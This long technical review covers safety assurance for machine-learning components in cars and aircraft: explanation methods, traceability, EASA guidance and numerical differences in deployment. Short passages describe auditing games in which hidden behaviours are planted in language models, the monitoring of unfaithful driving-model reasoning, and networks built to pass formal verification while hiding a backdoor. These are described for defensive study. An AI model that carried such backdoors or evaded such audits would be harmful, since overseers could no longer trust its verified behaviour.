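Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, which indicates hesitation at most, and the influential training images lowered the sound model's rating just as much. TCAV is also of limited help with unsuspected faults because it tests only named concepts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some post-hoc explanations may be able to reveal unknown cues. Even if explanations contain this information, people still have to notice it, and that was part of the participants' difficulty.

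### A shortcut in chest X-rays

Explanations have nevertheless helped expose a serious fault in medical models. In 2020, many researchers were training networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model from the usual kind of data, with 112,120 negative images from one American hospital system and 408 positive images collected from publications and websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. The model did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

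Heat maps suggested why. They often highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the markers radiographers use to tell left from right, which looked different in the two sources. The researchers also trained a pair of networks to make negative images look positive and vice versa, and the networks often added or removed the same markers.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested the suspicion by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size 1,000 times rarely or never had as large an effect. These results come from one pair of images, but they leave little doubt that the markers influenced the model.

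Testing in another hospital would not have been enough, because the model also used the patient's position in the image. Position differed between positive and negative patients in the Spanish data too, so using it could raise the model's score there as well. Heat maps gave the researchers a reason to examine position. By contrast, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that another model's heat maps highlighted heart-monitor wires and breathing tubes, but describes this only as "possibly" a sign of shortcuts, which is as firm a conclusion as heat maps alone can justify.

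### Why attribution scores can mislead

A theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to prefer direct tests like the marker swap. It applies to methods that give each input feature a share of the output and are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's share depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

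Suppose a detector's score depends only on the brightness of a coat, and is 0 at the baseline brightness of 0. In model A, the score rises steadily to 10 at brightness 0.5 and keeps rising. In model B, it rises to 12 at brightness 0.4, drops back to 10 at 0.5 and keeps falling. Under completeness, the attribution to brightness at 0.5 is 10 − 0 = 10 in both models, even though a slightly brighter coat would raise A's score and lower B's.

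The theorem generalises this. Imagine someone who uses only the attributions to decide whether a model responds to some feature near a given input. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none, both for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 for both. The result requires a model class that includes simple piecewise linear functions, a condition ordinary neural networks easily meet.

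This is a worst case, so attribution methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. However, the image tests concerned single pixels, whereas an assessor cares about larger features such as legs and zebra crossings. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to individual features fails even for very simple functions when some features are correlated, and that attribution to groups can handle those functions. Grouping doesn't solve the problem in general, because Bilodeau and colleagues extend their theorem to groups of features in more complicated models.

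Querying the model directly does come with a guarantee. The tester changes a feature at random $n$ times within a range $\delta$ and checks whether the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$. If the output can't change more than $L$ times as fast as the input, the test raises no false alarms, and

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. Ten features together need roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90%, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. DeGrave and colleagues did not need so many runs because the heat maps had already suggested which change to try.

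### Explanations with a guarantee

Some researchers want a mathematical proof to come with the explanation itself. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a sufficient explanation as a set $S$ of pixels that fixes the model's answer. As long as those pixels keep their values, the predicted class stays the same, even if every other pixel changes by up to $\varepsilon$:

$$x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S \;\text{ and }\; \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x') = \text{class}(x)$$

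The explanation is minimal if removing any single pixel from $S$ would break the guarantee. To find one, a program starts with the whole image and goes through the pixels one at a time, dropping each only if a verifier, a tool for proving properties of networks, confirms that the guarantee still holds without it. Each check must also leave out the pixels already dropped. If a detector can recognise a person from either leg, for example, the program can drop either leg but not both, and checking each leg separately would miss this. An image can therefore have several minimal explanations, in this case one for each leg.

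The number of proofs makes this slow. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, timed the standard procedure on a network with about 230,000 non-linear units, averaging over three images. It took about four hours for a handwritten digit and over seven hours for a small colour photograph. For the digits, the explanation contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average, each included because the verifier had run out of time without finding a change of class. A new variant separates pixels whose alteration can lead to a different class from those that the verifier couldn't settle. It took 74 minutes for a digit and 1.8 hours for a photograph, and found an average of 207 pixels of the first kind in the digits.

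*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration that includes Airbus, used faster but less exact proofs. For a traffic-sign network, the time fell from 185 seconds to 7.4, but the explanation was no longer guaranteed to be minimal. It still contained about 322 features, and the other features could change by only 0.01 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. The proof therefore covers faint noise in one image, but not rain or a different coat. An assessor would know for certain that, within that limit, those features were enough to determine the network's output, but would still have to work out what they had in common.

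### Can auditors find planted flaws?

Recent experiments on language models test usefulness more directly. In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and measure how much a tool helps an auditor, often an AI agent, find it. *AuditBench* (2026) used 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. Tools that used only the models' inputs and outputs did best overall, while tools that examined the network's internals helped with some models. The difficulty depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted, and models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on transcripts.

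An auditor can also succeed by getting the model to describe itself, which makes it hard to tell how much the interpretability tool helped. *Pando* (2026) separates the two effects with 720 models, each trained to follow a known decision tree over ten input fields. Some models explain their decisions faithfully, some give false explanations and some give none. The models that give none are the closest to a pedestrian detector, which can't answer questions about its decisions.

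Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. *AuditBench* notes that the extra training used to plant them tends to alter a small, interpretable part of the network, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's measured benefit carries over to behaviour that arose naturally. Neither paper tested a camera-based detector, so they give safety engineers a good experimental design but no figure to use in a safety case. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes grading interpretability claims by their evidence. It includes a tool in which a language model checks a written explanation for required items, but someone would still have to check that the evidence was sound.

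### When a driving model explains itself

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and produce both a trajectory for the car and text explaining it, such as a statement that the car is slowing for a pedestrian. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. The text can easily be unfaithful. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that some designs derive both outputs from the same visual features without making the trajectory depend on the text.

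*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested whether a driving model's written reasoning affects its trajectory by inserting contradictory reasoning for the same scene. The inserted texts prescribed emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The trajectories were nearly identical whenever a model had either the camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. The text had no measurable influence on the model Alpamayo 1.5 under any conditions, and it had a slight influence on the model OpenREAD only without the camera images.

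However, *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites a different benchmark, VLADriveBench, which found that reasoning shaped actions in a driving simulator for Alpamayo 1.5 but not for a third model, ORION. The benchmarks used different interventions and measured different things, which may explain the disagreement, but nobody has resolved it yet. A manufacturer could not cite either result to establish whether its own car's reasoning shapes its actions.

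Another test is to remove the object that the text mentions. If a model writes that it is braking for a cyclist, and deleting the cyclist changes the text but not the trajectory, the cyclist was probably not the reason for braking. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses deletions of this kind. Training can also make explanations somewhat more faithful. Gammelli and Pavone found that better reasoning was not consistently accompanied by a better trajectory, and then developed a training method that raised faithfulness by 4% and 18% over two alternatives.

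A run-time monitor could make some use of even unfaithful text. If a car accelerates while its text describes stopping for a child, something has evidently gone wrong. Agreement between the text and the trajectory would be much less informative, because both could rest on the same misreading of the image. *Drive the Thoughts* studies this kind of monitoring and finds that the two are hard to compare in practice, because the text refers to things in the scene while the trajectory is a list of coordinates.

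### What a safety case can use

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) argue for a wider role for explanations in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*. Medical models often lack an explicit specification, but clinicians can examine an explanation of the whole model and judge whether the model's predictions rest on valid clinical factors and agree with medical knowledge. Jia and colleagues apply this to a system that advises when to take patients off mechanical ventilation, and include the explanations in its safety argument. They conclude that explanations are valuable evidence but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety".

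This position is reasonable for a model whose inputs have clinical meanings. It is harder to defend for a model that takes camera images, where a heat map gives the expert only a bright region to judge. In both cases, the expert's approval is only as reliable as the explanation is faithful to the model, and that faithfulness needs its own evidence.

Explanations can be less reliable when they are used to find faults than when they serve as safety evidence. Suppose a heat map suggests that the detector relies on zebra crossings. The team can test this by editing the crossings out of its test images. If the detector does rely on them, the test will confirm this and the team can collect better training data. If the heat map is wrong, the team loses an afternoon. The chest X-ray study used explanations in this way.

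Explanations should suit accident investigation for similar reasons, although none of these experiments tested that use. The investigator knows which output was wrong and has time to try many changes. If the car stored the camera image and the manufacturer kept the exact version of the detector, the investigator can remove a parked car from the image, run the detector again and see whether it now finds the pedestrian. If a driving model writes out its reasons, the stored text would be a lead to check in the same way, not a record of why the car acted.

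Explanations have not yet supported the claim that a module is free of dangerous shortcuts, which is what an assessor would most like to know before approval. A pedestrian detector can have 500 tidy heat maps and still depend on something nobody thought to look for. If a supplier cites the heat maps as evidence that the detector doesn't need zebra crossings, the assessor can ask for its detection rate on images of the same streets with the crossings edited out.

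## Can a safety requirement be traced into a trained network?

In a conventional braking program, an assessor can look up what a line of code is for. Suppose hazard H3 is that the car brakes too late for a person ahead. The safety team derives requirement R12 from H3, which says that the car must start braking when the time to collision falls to 1.5 seconds, and not before. The unit design, the line of code that compares the time to collision with 1.5 seconds, and the test are all labelled R12. The test might use a closing speed of 10 metres per second, which puts the threshold at 15 metres, and check that the program brakes at 14.9 metres but not at 15.1.

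Traceability is the ability to follow these links in both directions. An assessor can work down from the hazards to find requirements that no code implements, such as one about reversing. The assessor can also work up from the code to find functions nobody asked for, such as a leftover test mode that switches off braking below 5 km/h. Such code is dangerous because the hazard analysis did not cover it. The links also make changes easier. If the threshold changes to 1.8 seconds, engineers can use the label to find the lines of code and tests that they need to recheck.

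### Where the chain breaks

The braking program relies on the pedestrian detector, whose requirement, R7, might be to find people in the car's path up to 60 metres away. R7 is easy to trace up to H3, but below R7 there is only a file of weights. SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting an ML standard for aviation. Their presentation of it, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrasts source code, which developers can trace to functional requirements, with the low-level design that training produces, which is "not directly traceable to functional needs". The standard was due in June 2026, but the committee's page on EUROCAE's website, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December.

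R7 is hard to trace partly because training adjusts all the weights together to reduce one average error, so no weight or layer is dedicated to R7. Interpretability tools can sometimes partly link a requirement to the network, and engineers from Motional and MIT have built one that translates a driving network's calculations into human concepts. But retraining can change the network's internal structure, so the team retraining it would have to find the link again for every new version.

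The other difficulty is that R7 has no complete specification, so the training images have to supply the missing detail. Salay and colleagues reject low training error as evidence that the model meets its specification, because training makes the model fit its examples by construction, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes the model as a specification learned from data, which is why a system can misbehave even though all its code is correct.

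*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde et al., 2022) suggests that engineers could treat the training data, and even the model's parameters, as detailed requirements. This would complete the lower part of the traceability chain, since anyone can compare the weights in the car with the weights on file. However, someone would still have to show that fifty million parameters together meet the requirement to "find people in the car's path", and no reviewer can do that.

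So traceability loses much of its protective value. If the detector can't recognise wheelchair users, no empty row in a list of requirements will reveal the gap. Unrequested functions are just as hard to spot. The chest X-ray model, for example, relied on radiographers' markers, and no reviewer could have found and deleted a line of code responsible for that.

### Requirements around the training step

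Since engineers can't trace R7 through the weights, under current guidance they set requirements for everything that goes into training and then check the trained network. Mattioli and colleagues propose that each requirement given to the ML component be covered by a requirement on the data, the model, or both. A model requirement sets a measurable target with a tolerance, for example that the detector must find at least 99% of pedestrians within 60 metres.

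The chain starts with the operating domain. EASA's *Concept Paper* asks applicants to break it down into parameters with ranges and to trace these to the conditions in which the whole system will operate. For the detector, the parameters might include light level, rain, distance, and image properties such as contrast and blur from vibration. One range can depend on another; for example, the maximum distance might be shorter in rain. If the module's ranges are narrower than the system's, another part of the system has to cover the difference. Experts then review the list.

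Each parameter leads to requirements on the images. EASA's list covers the origin of the data, the accuracy of the labels, how well the images represent the operating domain, and the independence of the test images from the training images. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats every data requirement as testable, so a script could reject a batch of images that fell below a quality threshold.

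One of EASA's suggestions for checking completeness is to divide the operating domain into boxes and count the data points in each. Six parameters, each split into five ranges, give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ boxes. At 200 images per box, the team needs about 3.1 million images, and a seventh parameter raises this to 15.6 million. The boxes also cover only the parameters someone thought to list. EASA acknowledges that nobody can codify every possible background, and the same is surely true of clothing and posture.

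EASA then wants the team to document the network's architecture, the learning algorithm, the method for choosing the initial weights, the training software and hardware, and the expected performance. The team also has to describe how the loss relates to the performance measures. A safety requirement can influence training directly through the loss. If H3 is a worse hazard than unnecessary braking, the developers might make a missed pedestrian count ten times as much as a false alarm. The factor of ten then has a documented reason, like the 1.5 seconds in R12, but its effect is far less certain. A heavier penalty should make misses rarer on average, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will detect a particular person.

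Developers also make choices that no higher requirement dictates, such as halving the image resolution so that the detector runs faster. A person of height $H$ at distance $Z$ appears in the image with a height of

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length of the camera in pixels. With $f = 1{,}000$, someone 1.8 metres tall appears 30 pixels high at 60 metres, and only 15 pixels high after the change. EASA calls the resulting rules derived requirements and wants the team to report them to the people responsible for the safety assessment, who can judge whether 15 pixels are enough for R7.

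### What a partial specification can do

The nine-foot limit on a pedestrian's height is an example of a partial specification. Salay and colleagues suggest building such properties into the training or checking them on the trained model. The development team can also put the rule in ordinary code after the network, where it is as traceable as the braking threshold. Nine feet is 2.74 metres, so with the camera described above, a pedestrian 20 metres away can't be more than 137 pixels high. The program discards any taller box at that distance as a false alarm.

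However, the rule depends on the car's estimate of the distance. Suppose a person 1.8 metres tall stands 20 metres away, which makes the box 90 pixels high, but the car estimates the distance as 40 metres. The program then calculates a height of 3.6 metres and discards a real pedestrian. The rule therefore creates a derived requirement that the car must not overestimate the distance to a person of this height by more than about 50%.

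This rule can only remove detections, so it never helps with a person the network has missed. A continuity rule could help, because someone standing in the open road can't disappear between two frames. But it needs at least one correct detection, so it can't cover a person the network never detects.

### Records of the model and its data

Once the team has tested the trained model, EASA asks for a description of it, which the engineers who build the deployed program then use. For this purpose the description has to include every layer and weight and the exact preparation of the images. (Whether the deployed program still behaves like the trained model is a separate question.)

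Many developers publish model cards and datasheets, which summarise a model or a dataset for its users. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) examines how much information relevant to requirements these documents contain, and how well standard requirements templates can capture it. To turn a model card's report of 96% accuracy on street images into a requirement, someone must decide what accuracy is necessary and under which conditions.

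The last part of the chain is version control. EASA applies it to the collected data, the training, validation and test sets, and the tools that transformed the data. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) calls for records of how each version of the model came about, from the raw data to the deployed program. If the detector misses a wheelchair user, an engineer can then look up how many training images contained wheelchairs, how people labelled them and whether the previous version made the same mistake. The records do not show what any individual weight does.

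*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) proposes using failures to explore alternative requirements for the data, the model and the whole system, and demonstrates this on an example from autonomous driving. For the missed wheelchair user, the team could require more images of wheelchairs, set a separate target for detecting them, or lower the car's maximum speed. The team should then link the new requirement to the failure that prompted it.

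The table follows the pedestrian requirement through the whole chain.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard H3 to requirement R7 | Review by safety engineers | Documented |
| R7 to the operating domain | List of parameters and ranges, expert review | Documented |
| Operating domain to training images | Counts for each condition, checks of labels | Tested for the listed conditions |
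| Images and settings to weights | Training records, stored versions | Documented |
| Weights back to R7 | Detection rate on separate test images | Tested on a sample |
| Height limit to the code after the network | A comparison in an ordinary program | Can be proved, given a correct distance |

The team can prove only one link here, and it lies outside the network. Within the chain for the network itself, the test against R7 matters most, because a team could document every other step perfectly and still produce a poor detector. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a similar worry about the draft aviation standard, which it thinks focuses too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the deployed product. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of each system, such as its expected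 error and its sensitivity to changes in the input, and to show that the deployed system meets them.

Co-author Darren Cofer works for Collins Aerospace, which has taken a small network through part of this process. The network recommends cruising altitudes to pilots and replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. The pilot makes the decision, so the function has a low integrity level, DAL D. Collins described the network's design and operating domain, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA approved a document setting out how such evidence could show compliance.

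This precedent is encouraging, but the task is much easier to specify than pedestrian detection. The older algorithm can presumably calculate the right altitude for as many test inputs as Collins wants, whereas no algorithm can supply the right answers for pedestrian detection in the same way.

### Separate modules or one network?

When the detector is a separate module, R7 at least applies to a specific component. In an end-to-end design, a single network converts sensor data into steering and braking commands. The team can still require that the car avoid pedestrians, but after a collision it is hard to tell whether the network failed to detect the person or detected them but produced the wrong command.

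Salay and colleagues recommended in 2017 that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end designs. The standard assumes a stable hierarchy of components, which lets assessors understand a complex system piece by piece. Any units inside an end-to-end network emerge during training and can change when the network is retrained. In some cases, such a network also needs an exponentially larger training set than a system with a programmed architecture. Salay and colleagues added that a modular design can have the same problems if one of its modules is too complex.

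The industry has largely moved in the opposite direction. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in 2025 that the company's earlier modular approach was "so much easier to debug", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He said Tesla abandoned it because human values were too hard to write as code. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* gives his example of a car that has to choose between driving through a puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. Tesla trains the network on human driving so that it learns such judgements.

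Elluswamy also argued, in a post that the blog qwagrox reproduces, that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is "ill-defined". This is a serious objection to modules, because if the detector passes on only a dog's position and speed, the planner can't use the dog's posture to judge whether it is about to cross. A team that fixes the interface in advance can test it, but may leave out information the car needs.

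Wayve, a British company that sells its system to carmakers, also makes a commercial argument. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that one general network spreads the cost over many applications. A funding announcement from Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan lists Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis as investors in Wayve and describes commercial robotaxi trials with Uber from 2026. These arguments concern performance and cost, and none of them identifies a part of the network to which a safety engineer could trace R7. Tesla's tools for interpreting and simulating its network come closer to addressing the problem, but a simulator mainly tests the behaviour of the whole car.

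Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, defends a middle position. It too trains its network end to end, with error signals passing through all the parts. But according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the network also produces outputs people can read, including objects and a map of the road, and a separate onboard layer checks each planned trajectory. Engineers can compare the list of objects with what was really in the scene, so they can apply R7 again.

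Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that a large collection of specialised modules became impossible to maintain, but says that pure end-to-end networks risk failures nobody can explain. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that such networks could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its operating scale. Axios points out that strict safety standards would also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing.

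Waymo's design restores only part of the chain. Its components also exchange learned lists of numbers that carry more information than the readable outputs. The driving decision might therefore depend on something that isn't in the list of objects, much as the bird classifiers used information from outside the named concepts. A correct list is evidence that the car detected the pedestrian, but not that the driving decision used the detection. Waymo also describes its checking layer as AI-based. A fixed physical limit in that layer is as traceable as R12, but any learned part needs its own safety argument.

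Waymo's reported tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes, compared with human drivers, reflects the whole system, including lidar and detailed maps, so it can't settle the argument about architecture. According to Understanding AI, the companies exaggerate their differences, and Wayve's own diagram contains a "safety expert sub-system", although Wayve has published little about how it works. For traceability, the label "end-to-end" matters less than whether the system produces intermediate outputs that engineers can test, and whether its driving depends on them.

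### Models trained by someone else

Most teams use transfer learning, which starts from a network that someone else has trained rather than from random weights. They usually freeze the early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges and colours, and retrain the later layers on their own images. A team can document its own training fully, but the frozen layers still depend on data the team may never have seen.

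EASA asks a team that reuses a model to compare the original task and operating domain with the new ones, and to check that the documentation is adequate. If the team buys a model and does not retrain it, the supplier's documentation can serve as evidence for several training objectives. If the documentation is insufficient, the team has to meet those objectives itself. One of them requires analysing the learning algorithm's stability, which is hardly possible without the training data. Read strictly, the guidance seems to exclude a model whose supplier discloses very little.

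EASA also wants the team to analyse the model's unused functions and prepare to deactivate them. A programmer can remove an unused function from a conventional software library, but a network that recognises both pedestrians and cats may use most of the same weights for both. The team can block the "cat" output, but the calculations behind it remain and may affect pedestrian detection.

Developers sometimes use a pretrained model because it has knowledge that nobody specified. Part of Waymo's system was trained using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and uses Gemini's knowledge of the world in rare situations. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane, and this part of the system can prompt the car to take another route. No requirement could list all such situations in advance, and deactivating everything outside the listed requirements would remove the knowledge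 that Gemini was used to provide. Waymo and Google have the same parent company, so Waymo may know more about Gemini's training data than an outside customer would.

Unknown training data also weaken the test against R7. EASA requires test images that are independent of the training images, but a team can't check for independence if the supplier trained the model on an undisclosed collection from the internet. That collection might have included a public set of street photographs, in which case the detector's score on those photographs would be too high. The team can avoid this by recording new test images in its own operating domain after the supplier releases the model.

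## Does the deployed program still behave like the trained model?

Suppose the pedestrian detector meets R7, the requirement to find people up to 60 metres away, on newly recorded test images. The team ran this test in the training software, probably on a large graphics processor (GPU) in a data centre. The car runs a different program on a smaller chip. Only if both programs find the same people does the result support the claim that the detector in the car meets R7.

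### What can change on the way to the chip

Engineers first freeze the model by turning the weights into constants and deleting everything used only for training. This shouldn't affect the outputs, but mistakes are possible. For example, some networks switch off random units during training, and if an engineer exports the model in training mode, the deployed detector will keep switching them off.

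The engineers then convert the model into a format that other tools can read. A common choice is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which describes a network as a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplication, and the data that flows between them. The conversion tool matches each layer to ONNX operators and can lose details, such as the exact rule for resizing an image.

Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little, such as those closest to zero. The pruned detector is smaller and faster, but it is a different network. Its average accuracy might hardly change even if it became worse at detecting wheelchair users.

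Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits. Training software typically uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, with about seven significant digits, whereas a small chip may run much faster with 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. Suppose the rounding step is 0.02. A weight of 0.114 is 5.7 steps, so the chip stores it as 6 steps, or 0.12. The error is only 0.006, but if the input to that weight is 50, the product is 6.0 instead of 5.7. Each unit adds up many such products. Their errors can partly cancel, because some weights round up and others round down, but this isn't guaranteed.

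Quantisation also limits the range. An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, so with this step the chip can't store a weight above 2.54. Adding 1 to 127 overflows, and someone has to specify whether the result stays at 127 or wraps round to −128.

EASA allows such optimisations after training if any change in the model's behaviour stays within stated tolerances. Otherwise, the team has to return to the training stage and verify the changed model there.

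Compilation then turns the model into instructions for a particular chip, and this can change the order of the calculations. Computers round after each operation, so the order matters. Double precision, the 64-bit floating-point format, keeps 53 binary digits, and just above $10^{16}$ it can represent only even numbers. The sum $10^{16} + 1$ therefore rounds back to $10^{16}$, and

$$(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16} = 0, \qquad (10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1 = 1.$$

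The numbers inside a network rarely differ this much in size, so the order usually affects only the last few digits.

Many processors can also multiply and add in one instruction, called a fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice. For example, if a machine that keeps two significant digits calculates 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2 with two roundings, it rounds 1.21 to 1.2 and gets 0, whereas rounding only at the end gives 0.01. Whether the deployed program uses this instruction depends on the compiler and its settings.

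Accelerators such as GPUs add further differences. A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors, and the order of addition can depend on which finishes first, so the same program may give slightly different outputs for the same image. GPU software also offers several algorithms for the same layer. For example, Winograd convolution needs fewer multiplications than the usual method but has larger rounding errors.

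EASA says existing hardware guidance doesn't account for the peculiarities of GPUs, which will need their own guidance. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, identifies a similar gap but prescribes no method for checking the outputs of kernels, the small routines that do a network's arithmetic on a chip. The paper proposes a written, testable specification for each class of kernel. A certification body could test chips against these specifications, but no such body exists yet for ML systems.

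### Proofs that fail in floating-point arithmetic

Small rounding differences matter most when a team relies on formal verification. A verifier might prove that a network will classify an image correctly even if every pixel's brightness changes by up to 0.1. A single misclassified image in that range would refute the proof. But most verifiers assume that the network uses exact arithmetic, and many make rounding errors of their own.

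In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard looked for such counterexamples in small image classifiers. They ran each network in five standard ways, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an image that the network misclassified even though the verifier had ruled this out. Winograd convolution, one of the five, failed most often, in 32 of 64 cases. They had adjusted the brightness of the original images so that the verifier could only just prove them safe, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found similar failures around unaltered test images.

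Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that someone can design a network whose actual behaviour differs radically from its verified behaviour. Such a network could pass verification and still contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. Very small changes to the weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks are possible.

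Even if a verifier's own arithmetic is sound, its proof may apply only to the full-precision network and not to the deployed program. An attacker can design a network that behaves well in one deployed environment and badly in another.

These researchers were all trying to cause failures. Networks normally tolerate small numerical changes, which is why quantisation works, and a detector is unlikely to miss a clearly visible pedestrian because the seventh digit of a number changed. A team that buys a trained model has more reason to worry about deliberate tampering. Either way, a safety case should cite a proof about the trained model as evidence about the deployed program only if the proof accounts for that program's arithmetic.

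### How much difference is acceptable?

EASA expects the team to state how far the deployed program's outputs may differ from the trained model's. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, show how to derive this tolerance from the performance requirements. Call the trained model $f_1$ and the deployed program $f_2$. If their outputs never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, then

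$$\text{average error of } f_2 \;\le\; \text{average error of } f_1 + \varepsilon.$$

Their main example is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight from flight data. The trained model's average error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, which left a margin of 0.017. The researchers calculated margins for seven other measures in the same way. The strictest margin allowed a difference of only 0.008 in $R^2$, the share of the variation in weight that the model accounts for. The researchers then compared several versions with the trained model on 4,288 test inputs. The first version in the table ran on an embedded processor, and the others ran on a server that imitated each number format.

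| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

FP16 and BF16 use the same amount of memory, but FP16 has 11 bits of precision and BF16 only 8. A supplier who says only that a detector uses "16-bit arithmetic" therefore leaves out an important detail, the precision of that arithmetic.

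This comparison needs no labels, because the expected outputs come from the trained model. The detector's team could therefore run it on millions of unlabelled street images. Valot and colleagues used their test set for convenience, but they warn that a test set may not be enough to check an implementation, since the largest rounding errors could occur on other inputs.

For a detector, the tolerance applies to the corners of each box. Testers often count a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted and labelled boxes is at least half of the area they cover together. Suppose a distant pedestrian's labelled box is 10 pixels wide and 30 high. The trained model's box has the same top left corner but is only 8 by 24 pixels, so the overlap is 192/300, or 64%. If the deployed program moves the bottom right corner one pixel left and one pixel up, the overlap falls to 161/300, or 54%.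 If it moves the corner two pixels each way, the overlap falls to 132/300, or 44%, and the detection no longer counts as correct. The same shift would hardly matter for a pedestrian close to the car.

EASA also wants the team to run the deployed program on the test set used for the trained model, explain any difference in the results, and recheck the program's stability and robustness. The team should compare the results image by image, because two versions with the same accuracy can miss different people.

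The strictest tolerance is zero, so every bit of the output must match. The team can then use the trained model's test results for the deployed program too. Valot and colleagues called zero tolerance "a quite hard constraint" in 2025, but a year later the Airbus Helicopters and ONERA researchers imposed it on a newer version of the weight estimator. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of nine combinations of processor, compiler, number format and settings, eight of which matched exactly on the test set. The ninth used the fused multiply-add instruction. One of the eight differed from it only in using a strict compiler setting that disables this instruction.

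This result is impressive, but it covers only a small network on ordinary avionics processors. A GPU that adds numbers in a different order on each run may produce different outputs from the same input. The researchers also had to adapt the network to the hardware by replacing some of its functions with simpler ones that keep values between 0 and 1. This let them prove that no intermediate result would exceed its permitted range, but it also changed the model, and they note that it may need further training to meet its accuracy requirement again.

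### Safer formats and predictable code

Engineers can check that a program computes the right result only if they have a precise definition of that result. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of description. The first gives only the mathematics. The second adds the number formats and what happens on overflow, the third adds the order of operations and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials, and the fourth specifies how the calculation runs on the hardware. ONNX mostly provides the first level, and some of its operator definitions lack critical details. It also doesn't define what should happen when a result is out of range, as with 127 + 1 in signed 8-bit integers.

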